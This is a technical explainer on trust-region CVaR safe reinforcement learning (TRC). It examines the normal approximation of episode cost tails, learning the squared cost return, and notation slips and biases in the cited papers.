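# The normal approximation of cost tails in trust-region CVaR safe reinforcement learning

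## Cost returns, worst-case averages and limited policy updates

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which measures harm or danger and must stay under a limit. The limit usually applies to the average cost over many episodes, but it can also apply to the average over only the worst episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) adds a CVaR limit to a trust-region method, which changes the agent's behaviour by a small, controlled amount at each update. It assumes that the total cost of an episode follows a normal distribution, so the mean and variance determine the whole tail. This assumption gives a short formula that is easy to differentiate, but it introduces error whenever real costs follow a different distribution.

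### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

In one Safety Gym task, for example, a small robot on a flat plane must drive to a goal point, and the layout changes at random between episodes. The benchmark comes from Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The version of the task in *Safe CoR* (2024) has eight hazard areas. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark and kept the basic rule that entering a hazard area incurs a cost.

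At every time step the robot is in some state s (its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action a. Its policy π is the rule for choosing: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Each action brings a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost c, which is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard area and 0 if not. The costs of an episode add up to the cost return

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

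where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a step inside a hazard at time 200 adds only 0.13 to the sum. C is a random variable, since the layout, the robot's choices and the physics can all differ between episodes.

J_R(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected cost return. The constrained problem, known as a constrained Markov decision process, is to find the policy with the highest J_R(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit.

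The main problem with subtracting a penalty for cost from the reward is that nobody knows the right penalty beforehand. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the resulting policies had very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5, they never learned to earn any reward. An engineer can instead state a limit on cost directly.

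Papers define the cost limit d in different ways that are easy to confuse. Achiam and colleagues apply d to the discounted sum of costs. Kim and Oh set the limit at d/(1−γ), the discounted sum of a constant cost of d per step, so their d is a kind of per-step average. *Safe CoR* sets d = 0.025 for the goal task; if that is also a per-step figure, it allows 25 costly steps in an episode of 1,000. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) also uses a limit of 25, but applies it to the undiscounted total. Its implementations train on discounted sums and evaluate on undiscounted ones, so a policy whose costs come late in the episode can look better in training than in evaluation.

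### The worst tenth

A limit on J_C does not determine how the cost is spread across episodes. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a robot incurs a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averages 100, four times the budget. A second robot that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode never exceeds the budget, but a constraint on the mean cannot distinguish it from the first because both have a mean of 10.

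The gap also appears in experiments. On one navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 19 for policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), and an average of 139 over the worst tenth.

Two measures of the tail come from finance. Both need a tail mass α, the share of outcomes counted as the worst, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Value at risk is the smallest cost z with P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α, which is roughly where the tail begins. It does not measure how large the costs beyond that point are. In the 90/10 example, P(C ≤ 0) is 0.9, so the value at risk at α = 0.1 is 0, and it would still be 0 if each of the ten bad episodes had a cost of a million.

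CVaR averages over the whole tail:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the cost return, the smallest cost z with P(C ≤ z) ≥ u. In the example, every quantile above 0.9 is 100, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. As α shrinks, the CVaR rises or stays the same, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the mean.

Kim and Oh instead define CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost exceeds the value at risk. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ for discrete ones, such as the distribution of a count of steps inside hazard areas. In the 90/10 example with α = 0.2, the value at risk is still 0. The expected cost is 100 given a cost above 0, and 10 given a cost of 0 or more. But the worst fifth of episodes consists of ten at 100 and ten at 0, so its average is 50. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional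 value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe this as splitting an atom of probability. The atom is the probability exactly at the value at risk (here, the 90 zero-cost episodes), and the tail includes only enough of it to reach mass α. Their α is a confidence level, so their 0.95 corresponds to a tail mass of 0.05.

The integral definition also matches the simplest estimate from data, which is the average of the worst nα of n independent outcomes. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, this is the mean cost of the ten costliest episodes. Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that this average converges to the CVaR with probability 1, even for distributions where the sample quantile does not converge.

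There is one more way to write CVaR, a minimisation formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev developed:

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α }

For the 90/10 example with α = 0.2, the choice z = 0 gives 0 + 10/0.2 = 50 again.

### Judging a policy from another policy's data

In each round of training, the agent runs its current policy π for some episodes, and the algorithm uses the data to choose a new policy π′. The new policy has to satisfy the constraint, even though all the data comes from π.

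The usual tools for this are value functions. V_C(s) is the expected cost return under π from state s onwards, and Q_C(s, a) is the same with the first action fixed at a. Their difference, A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s), is the cost advantage: how much more or less cost action a brings than π's usual behaviour in that state. Rewards have an advantage function of the same form. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, build on an identity that links two policies through the advantage. For costs it reads

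J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s from d_π′ and a from π′

where d_π′ is the discounted state distribution of π′, the frequency with which π′ visits each state when a visit at time t has weight (1−γ)γᵗ. The identity is exact. It is also not much use as it stands, because d_π′ depends on running π′.

Schulman and colleagues' fix is to take the states from d_π instead. The actions need no such approximation, because an importance ratio, π′(a|s)/π(a|s), can correct for them. If the robot turned left half the time under π and would turn left 60% of the time under π′, each recorded left turn counts 1.2 times and each recorded right turn 0.8 times. This gives a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's mean cost from the old policy's data:

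J_C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) · E[(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) · A_C(s, a)], with s from d_π and a from π

When π′ = π, the surrogate equals the true mean and has the same gradient. As π′ moves away from π, the surrogate becomes less accurate because it doesn't account for the new states that the robot's new actions lead to.

Two measures of distance between action distributions p and q matter here. Total variation distance is half the sum of |p − q| over all actions, and KL divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q). In the left-right example, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence, with the old policy first, is 0.0204. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.101 in this example. KL divergence is not symmetric. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first, while Achiam and colleagues put the new one first, but the order hardly matters for small changes.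 Swapping it in the example gives 0.0201.

Achiam and colleagues showed that the true J_C(π′) exceeds the surrogate by at most 2γε/(1−γ)² times the total variation distance between π and π′, averaged over the states that π visits. Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage when actions come from π′.

### The trust-region step

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) maximises the reward surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies at or below δ. The policies that meet this limit form the trust region. The underlying theory supports a penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state, but the theoretical penalty is so heavy that steps become tiny. Enforcing a separate limit in every state is also impractical, so Schulman and colleagues imposed a hard limit on the average, with δ = 0.01 in their locomotion experiments.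 Changing the probability of a left turn from 50% to 60% in every state would produce an average KL divergence about twice that limit.

CPO adds the condition that the cost surrogate stays at or below d. For a neural network with thousands of parameters the exact problem is too expensive, so Achiam and colleagues approximate it near the current policy. If x is the change in the parameters, the step solves

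maximise gᵀx subject to v + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g is the gradient of the reward surrogate, b the gradient of the cost surrogate, and v = J_C(π) − d the current violation, negative when the policy is within its limit. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The KL term needs a quadratic approximation because both its value and its gradient are zero at x = 0. Geometrically, the KL limit is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, the cost limit slices it with a flat plane, and the solution is the point furthest in direction g on the permitted side. With a single constraint there is an analytical solution. A line search then shortens the step until the surrogate constraints hold on the sampled data.

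Under the linear approximation, the cost can fall by at most √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b) within the trust region. If v is larger than this, the plane does not intersect the ellipsoid, and no policy in the region meets the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b))·H⁻¹b, which ignores reward and lowers the estimated cost as far as the trust region allows.

If CPO solves its surrogate problem exactly, the expected cost return is guaranteed to be at most d + √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)². This guarantee is weak, since the extra term is about 1,400ε when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The case for the method is mostly empirical, and the evidence is mixed. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held costs close to the limit on their own tasks, but Ray and colleagues found that it did poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty weight during training. More recently, *Embedding Safety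 into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reshapes the geometry of the trust region so that it contains only safe policies.

### Why a tail average does not fit

When the limit applies to CVaR rather than the mean, a Lagrangian method can measure the CVaR of the policy it has just run and raise the penalty weight if the CVaR is too high. Kim and Oh wanted to avoid this approach because the weights can oscillate and destabilise training. A trust-region method, however, must predict the CVaR of every candidate policy in the region before any of them has run. The prediction must also be differentiable, because computing the step requires the gradient b. Oh's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this as the requirement that comes with choosing trust regions.

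The prediction works for the mean because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. J_C(π) is 1/(1−γ) times the average step cost over the discounted state distribution, and each step contributes the same amount whatever else happens in the episode. A tail average can't be written this way, because a step inside a hazard area affects CVaR only if the whole episode ends up among the worst. For example, the 90/10 robot and the steady robot each spend 1,000 steps in hazard areas over 100 episodes. Pooled across episodes, the two sets of steps could be identical, yet the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100 for the 90/10 robot and 10 for the steady one. The minimisation formula has the same problem. For a fixed z it contains an ordinary expectation, but of max(C − z, 0), which depends on the episode's total cost and can't be split into a separate term for each step.

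One could reweight whole episodes instead of single steps, using the product of the importance ratios of every action in the episode. This is correct in principle, but a ratio of only 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a product of about 21,000, so a few episodes would dominate the estimate. At α = 0.1, the average already uses only a tenth of the probability mass.

The normal assumption avoids these problems because it requires much less than the full distribution. If C is normal, its CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The mean and the expected square of C can both be computed step by step, so each can have its own advantage function and surrogate.

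## Tail cost from a mean and a standard deviation

If the cost return C follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

CVaR_α(C) = μ + k(α)σ, with k(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Here φ is the standard normal density, φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The coefficient k(α) depends only on the tail mass, so a program can compute it once, before training starts.

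The formula follows from the integral definition of CVaR. A normal cost return equals μ + σZ, where Z is standard normal, so its u-quantile is μ + σΦ⁻¹(u). The average over the worst α share is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ [μ + σΦ⁻¹(u)] du, with u from 1 − α to 1

The interval has length α, so the constant μ comes out unchanged:

CVaR_α(C) = μ + (σ/α) ∫ Φ⁻¹(u) du, with u from 1 − α to 1

Now substitute u = Φ(z), so that du = φ(z) dz. The lower limit becomes q = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) and the upper limit becomes infinity:

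CVaR_α(C) = μ + (σ/α) ∫ zφ(z) dz, with z from q to ∞

The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), and φ(z) goes to 0 as z grows, so the integral equals φ(q):

CVaR_α(C) = μ + σφ(q)/α

The normal density is symmetric around zero, so q = −Φ⁻¹(α) and φ(q) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)), which gives the formula. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) calls the result well known and proves it in one step using the inverse Mills ratio, φ(q)/(1 − Φ(q)), which is the mean of a standard normal variable given that it exceeds q.

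In TRC, μ is J_C(π). Kim and Oh write J_S(π) for the expected square of the cost return, so σ = √(J_S(π) − J_C(π)²).

### The coefficient at different tail masses

| Tail mass α | Value at risk, in standard deviations above the mean | k(α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.798 |
| 0.25 | 0.674 | 1.271 |
| 0.125 (TRC) | 1.150 | 1.647 |
| 0.1 | 1.282 | 1.755 |
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 2.063 |
| 0.01 | 2.326 | 2.665 |

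The coefficient rises by only about half from the worst tenth of episodes to the worst hundredth. The gap between the two columns also shrinks, from 0.47 standard deviations at α = 0.1 to 0.34 at α = 0.01, because outcomes beyond the value at risk lie close to it when the distribution is normal. For an exponential distribution, the gap is one full standard deviation at every α, by the formulas of Norton and colleagues.

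TRC's settings include α = 0.125 and d = 0.025. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit d/(1−γ) is 2.5. A policy with J_C = 1 and J_S = 1.64 has a variance of 1.64 − 1² = 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so its estimated tail cost is 1 + 1.647 × 0.8 = 2.32, which is within the limit. A second policy with the same mean but J_S = 2 has a standard deviation of 1 and an estimated tail cost of 2.65, which exceeds the limit. With a mean of 1, the standard deviation can be at most 0.91 at α = 0.125 and at most 0.56 at α = 0.01.

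*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022), which extends TRC to data collected by older policies, explains in a footnote how to choose α, and this rule accounts for the value 0.125. An engineer who wants fewer than 25 violations in 1,000 steps, with 95% probability, should set d = 25/1,000 and pick the α for which k(α) = Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. That α is almost exactly 0.125. For a normal cost return, μ + 1.645σ is both the average of the worst eighth of episodes and the level that 95% of episodes stay below. For other distributions, these are two different numbers, and the formula need not equal either.

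### From driving rewards to episode costs

The formula reached TRC through two earlier methods. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) used it to train simulated cars to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. The method has an actor, a neural network that chooses actions, and a critic, a second network that evaluates them. For each state and action, the critic outputs the mean and variance of the future reward, and the actor learns to maximise the CVaR that the formula gives. Because the bad tail of a reward is the low one, the formula subtracts the multiple of the standard deviation instead of adding it. The method has no separate cost or cost limit, and a collision gives a reward of −50. Both networks also take α as an input, and Tang and colleagues drew a new α for each training episode so that one policy could cover a range of levels of risk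 aversion.

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) applies the normal assumption to costs instead of rewards, which turns the minus sign into a plus. It adds a cost critic to soft actor-critic, a method that learns from stored data and encourages varied actions. At every time step, WCSAC limits the estimated CVaR of future cost given the current state and action, and enforces the limit with a Lagrangian weight.

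Kim and Oh replaced the Lagrangian weight with a trust region. Their method, TRC, applies the formula once, to the cost return of the whole episode from a randomly drawn starting state, instead of to each state and action as before.

### What α stands for

Anyone implementing the formula from these papers has to check the notation. Tang and colleagues print the coefficient as φ(α)/Φ(α), but define α as a share of outcomes between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1 this gives 0.397/0.540 = 0.735, less than half the correct 1.755. The expression is correct when evaluated at the quantile Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.282, so this is probably a slip in notation.

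The slip would matter a lot, though, if the experiments used the printed coefficient. That coefficient equals k(Φ(α)), so at α = 0.1 it corresponds to the worst 54% of outcomes. As α runs from 0 to 1, it covers only tail masses from 50% to 84%, so the tail cost never reduces to the mean. The driving results don't show which coefficient was used. Under the training conditions, the collision rate on the left turn was 15% at α = 1 and zero at α = 0.3 and below, but both coefficients shrink as α grows, so either could produce that pattern.

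Yang and colleagues give the correct coefficient, as do Kim and Oh in both papers. However, Kim and Oh use α with two meanings in the off-policy paper. They first define CVaR by the minimisation formula, with a factor of 1/(1−α), where α is a confidence level such as 0.9. Their normal formula then uses φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α, where α is a tail mass such as 0.1. The experiments treat α as a tail mass, since α = 1 turns the constraint into one on the mean.

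Using a confidence level of 0.9 in the normal formula gives a coefficient of 0.195 instead of 1.755. The program would still run, but it would enforce roughly a limit on the average cost. Norton and colleagues also use a confidence level, but they consistently divide by 1 − α.

A smaller source of error is the notation in the original TRC paper. Kim and Oh use the standard deviation as the second parameter of the normal distribution when they introduce the formula, but use the variance a few lines later.

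### Why assume a normal distribution?

The main reason is speed. Tang and colleagues needed a CVaR at every update, for every state and action in the batch and for many values of α, and they judged sampling far too expensive for that. Yang and colleagues made the same argument for long episodes, and Kim and Oh for general distributions. The formula also gives the gradient for the trust-region step cheaply:

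∇(μ + kσ) = ∇μ + (k/2σ)∇σ²

The gradients of the mean and the variance are therefore enough, as long as σ is not zero.

Speed is a good reason to use a closed formula, but it doesn't favor the normal distribution over others that have one. Norton and colleagues derive closed formulas for many other distributions, including the lognormal, which has a long right tail and takes only positive values. Its mean and variance determine it completely, so the algorithm would have nothing more to learn. For the first policy in the worked example, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8, a lognormal cost return has a CVaR of 2.62 at α = 0.125, while the normal formula gives 2.32. The limit is 2.5, so whether the policy meets it depends on the assumed distribution. The lognormal is not clearly better, since it can't represent episodes with zero cost.

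Tang and colleagues also mention in passing that the normal is the maximum-entropy distribution. This is true among distributions on the whole real line with a given mean and variance, so the normal assumes the least beyond those two values. But costs can't be negative, and a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8 puts 10.6% of its probability below zero.

They defend the shape more directly in an appendix, where they say the normal distribution's thin tails are not very restrictive because the loss from a collision is bounded. A bound rules out the most extreme tails, but it doesn't make the formula accurate, because a rare bounded loss can still lie far from the mean relative to the standard deviation. Suppose a left turn ends in a collision one time in ten and otherwise takes 50 steps, which earns 28.4 under their reward function. Ignoring discounting, the worst tenth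 of outcomes averages −50. The mean is 20.6 and the standard deviation is 23.5, so the normal formula estimates that average as about −21.

The bound is even less helpful in TRC's Safety Gym tasks. Each step costs at most 1, so with γ = 0.99 the cost return can reach almost 100, 40 times the limit. Kim and Oh's other task uses a wheeled robot called Jackal. Contact with an obstacle ends the episode and adds a cost equal to the number of steps remaining, so a single contact can make an episode's cost much higher than the rest.

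Tang and colleagues suggested heavy-tailed and mixture distributions for future work, and Yang and colleagues suggested other ways to model the uncertainty of the cost critic. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) later reported excellent results with quantile regression, which learns the quantiles of the distribution directly.

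### One distribution for every layout

Another defence, in the appendix, is that Tang and colleagues assume normality only for the distribution given a particular state and action. They accept that the distribution for a state alone, which pools all the actions the policy might take there, could have several peaks.

The assumption that costs are normally distributed is doubtful in the paper's own simulator, even for a single state and action. The simulator assigns each of the other cars a random behaviour, and in the left-turn training runs 80% ignored the learning car and 20% accelerated. The networks receive the positions, headings and speeds of nearby cars but not their assigned behaviours, so the same state and action can lead to a clean turn or a crash.

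The defence does not apply to TRC at all, because its single normal distribution covers whole episodes and the Safety Gym layout differs from one episode to the next. Some layouts leave a clear path while others have a hazard in the way, so the distribution pools outcomes over layouts as well as actions.

Pooling does not spoil the variance. By the law of total variance,

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s₀)] + Var(V_C(s₀))

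where s₀ is the starting state. The first term is the average spread within a layout, the second is the spread between the expected costs of different layouts, and J_S − J_C² contains both. What pooling changes is the shape, because a mixture of normal distributions with different means is generally not normal.

Suppose the cost return is exactly normal within every layout, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a mean of 1 in easy layouts and 5 in hard ones. If a tenth of the layouts are hard, the pooled mean is 1.4 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.24. The normal formula then gives a CVaR of 3.57 at α = 0.1, but the worst tenth of episodes comes almost entirely from hard layouts and averages 5.0. If half of the layouts are hard, the pooled mean is 3 and the pooled standard deviation is 2.02, so the formula gives 6.55 and overestimates the true CVaR of 5.42.

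The pooled distribution is still normal in some cases, such as when the spread is the same within every layout and the layouts' mean costs are normally distributed. Random hazard placement gives no particular reason to expect this, especially for a careful policy, whose expected cost may be near zero in most layouts and much higher in a few.

TRC also cannot use the narrower assumption by computing a CVaR for each layout and averaging the results. When a tenth of the layouts are hard, this average is 1.93, far below the true CVaR of 5.0, because the worst tenth of all episodes does not consist of the worst tenth from each layout. WCSAC avoids pooling the layouts by applying its limit separately at each step, but this constraint is different and often stricter. In a hard layout, it would compare that layout's CVaR of 5.53 with the limit, however rare such layouts are.

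### What remains without normality

An algorithm can estimate μ + k(α)σ and keep it under a limit for any cost return with a finite variance, whatever the shape of its distribution. If the distribution is normal, this sum equals CVaR; otherwise the two can differ.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, call TRC's constraint a mean-std constraint and define it as the mean plus k(α) times the standard deviation, with no assumption about the distribution. Their critic learns quantiles of the cost return, which carry more information about the shape than two moments do, but the constraint still uses only the mean and standard deviation. This fits the view that the formula is attractive mainly because it works easily with a trust region.

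Landsman and Valdez (2003) proved in *Tail Conditional Expectations for Elliptical Distributions* that the same formula, with a different coefficient on the standard deviation, gives the tail average of any symmetric distribution from the elliptical family with finite variance. By the formulas of Norton and colleagues, the coefficient at α = 0.1 is 1.68 for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, 1.79 for a logistic and 1.85 for a Laplace, all close to the 1.755 for a normal distribution.

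If two policies' cost distributions differ only by a shift and a stretch, the same coefficient is correct for both. A fixed coefficient fails when the shape of the distribution changes during training, for example because more episodes end with no cost.

A non-normal distribution can match the formula at a single α by coincidence, but not at every α, because the CVaR values across all α determine every quantile and therefore the whole distribution.

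The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is seriously flawed as a risk measure in its own right because it lacks monotonicity, the requirement that a cost which is never higher must not count as riskier. Monotonicity is one of the four properties that Landsman and Valdez list as defining a coherent risk measure. Suppose one policy has a cost return of 10 in every episode, and another has 10 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest. The second is never worse than the first, and CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10 for both. The mean-std measure is 10 for the first policy and 5 + 1.755 × 5 = 13.8 for the second, which is more than any episode costs. With a limit of 12, the first policy would satisfy the constraint and the second would violate it, and an algorithm could bring the second within the limit by raising the cost of its zero-cost episodes.

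## Learning the mean and the square of the cost return

TRC's constraint uses the mean J_C and the expected square J_S of the cost return C. Averages of C and C² over the latest episodes can estimate J_C and J_S, but the trust-region step also depends on how each action changes them. TRC therefore learns two functions of the state, the cost value V_C(s) and the square value S_C(s) = E[C² | s₀ = s].

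### The recursion for squares

Suppose the robot is in state s, incurs a cost c and arrives in state s′. If Z′ is the cost return from s′ onwards, the cost return from s is c + γZ′, and its square is

(c + γZ′)² = c² + 2γcZ′ + γ²Z′²

Once s′ is known, earlier costs have no further bearing on what happens next. The average of Z′ is then V_C(s′), and the average of Z′² is S_C(s′). Averaging over actions and next states gives

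S_C(s) = E[c² + 2γc·V_C(s′) + γ²·S_C(s′)]

The recursion for the mean cost return is V_C(s) = E[c + γV_C(s′)]. The recursion for the expected square of the return has the same form, with c² + 2γc·V_C(s′) as the cost of a step and γ² as the discount factor. So the standard methods for learning value functions also apply to the expected square.

Sobel first derived these equations in 1982, for discounted problems that never end. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, extended them to undiscounted episodes and showed that they have a unique solution if the policy always has some chance of reaching the end. The recursion also needs less data, because each trajectory helps to estimate the value of every state it passes through. Tamar and colleagues used 3,000 trajectories to map the standard deviation of the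 return in a simulated maze, and 1,250,000 to make a comparison map from the sample variance at each point.

### A short chain by hand

Take γ = 0.9 and three states. At the start, the robot incurs no cost. It then finishes with probability 0.8 or drifts to the edge of a hazard with probability 0.2. A step at the edge costs 1, after which the robot either finishes or slides inside, with equal probability. A step inside costs 1 and ends the episode. Working backwards:

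| State | V_C | S_C | Variance, S_C − V_C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge | 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.45 | 1 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.305 | 0.2025 |
| Start | 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.45 = 0.261 | 0.81 × 0.2 × 2.305 = 0.373 | 0.305 |

The cost return from the start is 0 with probability 0.8, 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 1.71 with probability 0.1, which confirms the mean and variance in the last row.

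The standard deviation is 0.553, so the normal formula estimates the CVaR at α = 0.1 as 0.261 + 1.755 × 0.553 = 1.23. The true value is 1.71. Both moments are exact here, so the gap comes from the shape of the distribution, and learning them more accurately cannot reduce it. Errors in the learned moments can widen the gap or happen to offset it.

### Learning the variance directly

The critics of Tang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues output a variance instead of a square. Their recursion comes from the one for squares by subtracting the squared mean. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, give a more compact form, which for the ordinary return is

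Var(s) = E[δ² + γ²·Var(s′)], with δ = c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s)

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, or how much worse one step turned out than predicted. At the start of the chain, δ is 1.044 with probability 0.2 and −0.261 with probability 0.8, so E[δ²] is 0.272. Adding 0.81 × 0.2 × 0.2025 = 0.033 gives 0.305 again.

The two forms agree on average when V_C is exact, but they behave differently on single samples. If the robot goes straight from the start to the finish, the longer form gives a variance target of −0.261² = −0.068, while the compact form gives +0.068 and can't go negative because it is a sum of squares.

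Sherstan and colleagues compared the compact form with the method that learns squares, using a chain of four states with noisy rewards. The two performed similarly with equal step sizes. When the mean learned ten times faster than the square, the squares method's variance estimate fell well below zero before recovering, because the square lagged behind the mean. In a more complex problem, they deliberately introduced fixed errors into the value function. The squares method was then closer to the true variance on average, but its estimates fluctuated much more and its overall error was larger.

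Direct variance learning looks better on this evidence, but it does not suit TRC's constraint. J_S is the average of S_C over starting states. The variance over all episodes is not an average of this kind, because it includes differences in mean cost between starting states as well as the variance within each one. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes more generally that the expected total and the expected squared total are linear in the probabilities of the process, while the variance is not. TRC relies on this linearity to predict J_S for a policy that has not yet run.

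### TRC's networks and advantages

Kim and Oh use separate networks for the reward value, the cost value and the square value, each with two hidden layers of 512 units. The first two have linear outputs. The square-value network ends in a softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. Its temporal-difference error is

δˢₜ = cₜ² + 2γcₜ·V_C(sₜ₊₁) + γ²·S_C(sₜ₊₁) − S_C(sₜ)

The paper prints the terms on the right with the index t + k, apparently left over from the derivation. A single error describes one step, so TRC combines it with later ones through generalised advantage estimation:

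Âˢₜ = δˢₜ + (γ²λ)·δˢₜ₊₁ + (γ²λ)²·δˢₜ₊₂ + …

λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one observed step and relies on the networks for the rest, so it has low variance but carries over the networks' errors. At λ = 1, it uses all the later steps and is noisier. The weight contains γ² instead of the γ used for ordinary costs. With γ = 0.99 and TRC's λ of 0.97, the weight is multiplied at each step by 0.951 for squares and 0.960 for costs. The target for training the square-value network is the advantage plus the current S_C(sₜ).

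The derivation compares an estimate based on k observed steps with one based on k + 1. On a single trajectory, the difference is

γ²ᵏ·δˢₜ₊ₖ + 2γᵏ·P·δₜ₊ₖ

where P is the discounted cost of the first k steps and δ is the error for ordinary costs. The second term averages to zero if V_C is exact, so it disappears from the formula. A learned V_C is never exact, though, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. At λ = 1, the target for the mean is the observed cost return, with no network involved. The target for the square is not the observed C² but the sum of γ²ⁱ(cᵢ² + 2γcᵢ·V_C(sᵢ₊₁)) over the episode, which still depends on the cost-value network. In the chain, if the network gives V_C = 0.8 inside the hazard instead of 1, the average target for the square at the start is 0.344 instead of 0.373, however many episodes the robot runs.

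Kim and Oh compared λ = 0, 0.97 and 1 on the point-robot goal task. Their score is the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations. The score curve for λ = 1 was similar to that for 0.97, but its policies violated the constraint more often on average, which Kim and Oh attribute to noisy targets. The score was lowest with λ = 0, which they attribute to bias in the policy gradient. These results support an intermediate λ for the algorithm as a whole, but they don't show how much the square value contributed, because the algorithm uses the same λ for rewards, costs and squares. In their later work on quantile critics, Kim and colleagues again warn that one-step targets can make a policy too conservative or too risky, and they also use a λ-weighted target.

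### The square-root loss

TRC trains the reward and cost values with ordinary squared error, but uses a different loss for the square value. Its form comes from the 2-Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two normal distributions, the squared distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Tang and colleagues train their critic on this quantity, although they print it as the distance itself. Yang and colleagues split it in two, with the first term as the loss for the mean and the second as the loss for the variance. Written in terms of variances, the second term is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2√(σ₁²σ₂²). Kim and Oh keep this expression but replace the variances with square values:

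S + T − 2√(S·T) = (√S − √T)²

where S is the network's output and T is the target. This is no longer the distance between two normal distributions unless their means are zero, but it's still zero only when S = T.

The square-root loss biases S downward when the target T is random. It is smallest at S = (E[√T])², which is below the average target, the value that minimizes squared error. If T is 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the average is 10 but the square-root loss is smallest at S = 1. TRC's targets vary less than this because they are partly made up of the network's own predictions, but those predictions have the same downward bias. An implementation that takes J_S from this network would therefore tend to underestimate the tail cost, most of all when costs are rare and large. The variance loss in WCSAC has the same weakness.

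In the off-policy version, Kim and Oh train the square value with squared error, which removes this bias. They also compute J_C and J_S from fresh data rather than reading them from the networks. J_C comes from the observed costs alone, while J_S is

J_S = (1/(1−γ²)) · E[c² + 2γc·V_C(s′)]

with a weight proportional to γ²ᵗ on the step at time t. The square-value network then affects only the advantages, but V_C still enters J_S.

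Learning from old data is also difficult because the targets need importance ratios to correct for the change of policy. *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning* (2016) derives a recursion for the second moment of a reweighted return. Because the recursion squares the ratio, the effective discount factor can exceed 1 and the second moment can be infinite. Kim and Oh cap each ratio at 1, so the weight on later corrections is multiplied by at most γ²λ at each step.

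### From moment errors to the tail estimate

Small errors ΔJ_C and ΔJ_S change the estimated tail cost, J_C + kσ, by approximately

(1 − kJ_C/σ)·ΔJ_C + (k/2σ)·ΔJ_S

The first coefficient is negative whenever J_C is larger than σ/k, or about 0.57σ at α = 0.1. Overestimating the mean then makes the policy look safer, because the formula subtracts a larger square from J_S. In the earlier example with J_C = 1 and J_S = 1.64, the estimate at α = 0.125 was 2.32. If the algorithm overestimates J_C as 1.1 and gets J_S right, the estimate falls to 2.18.

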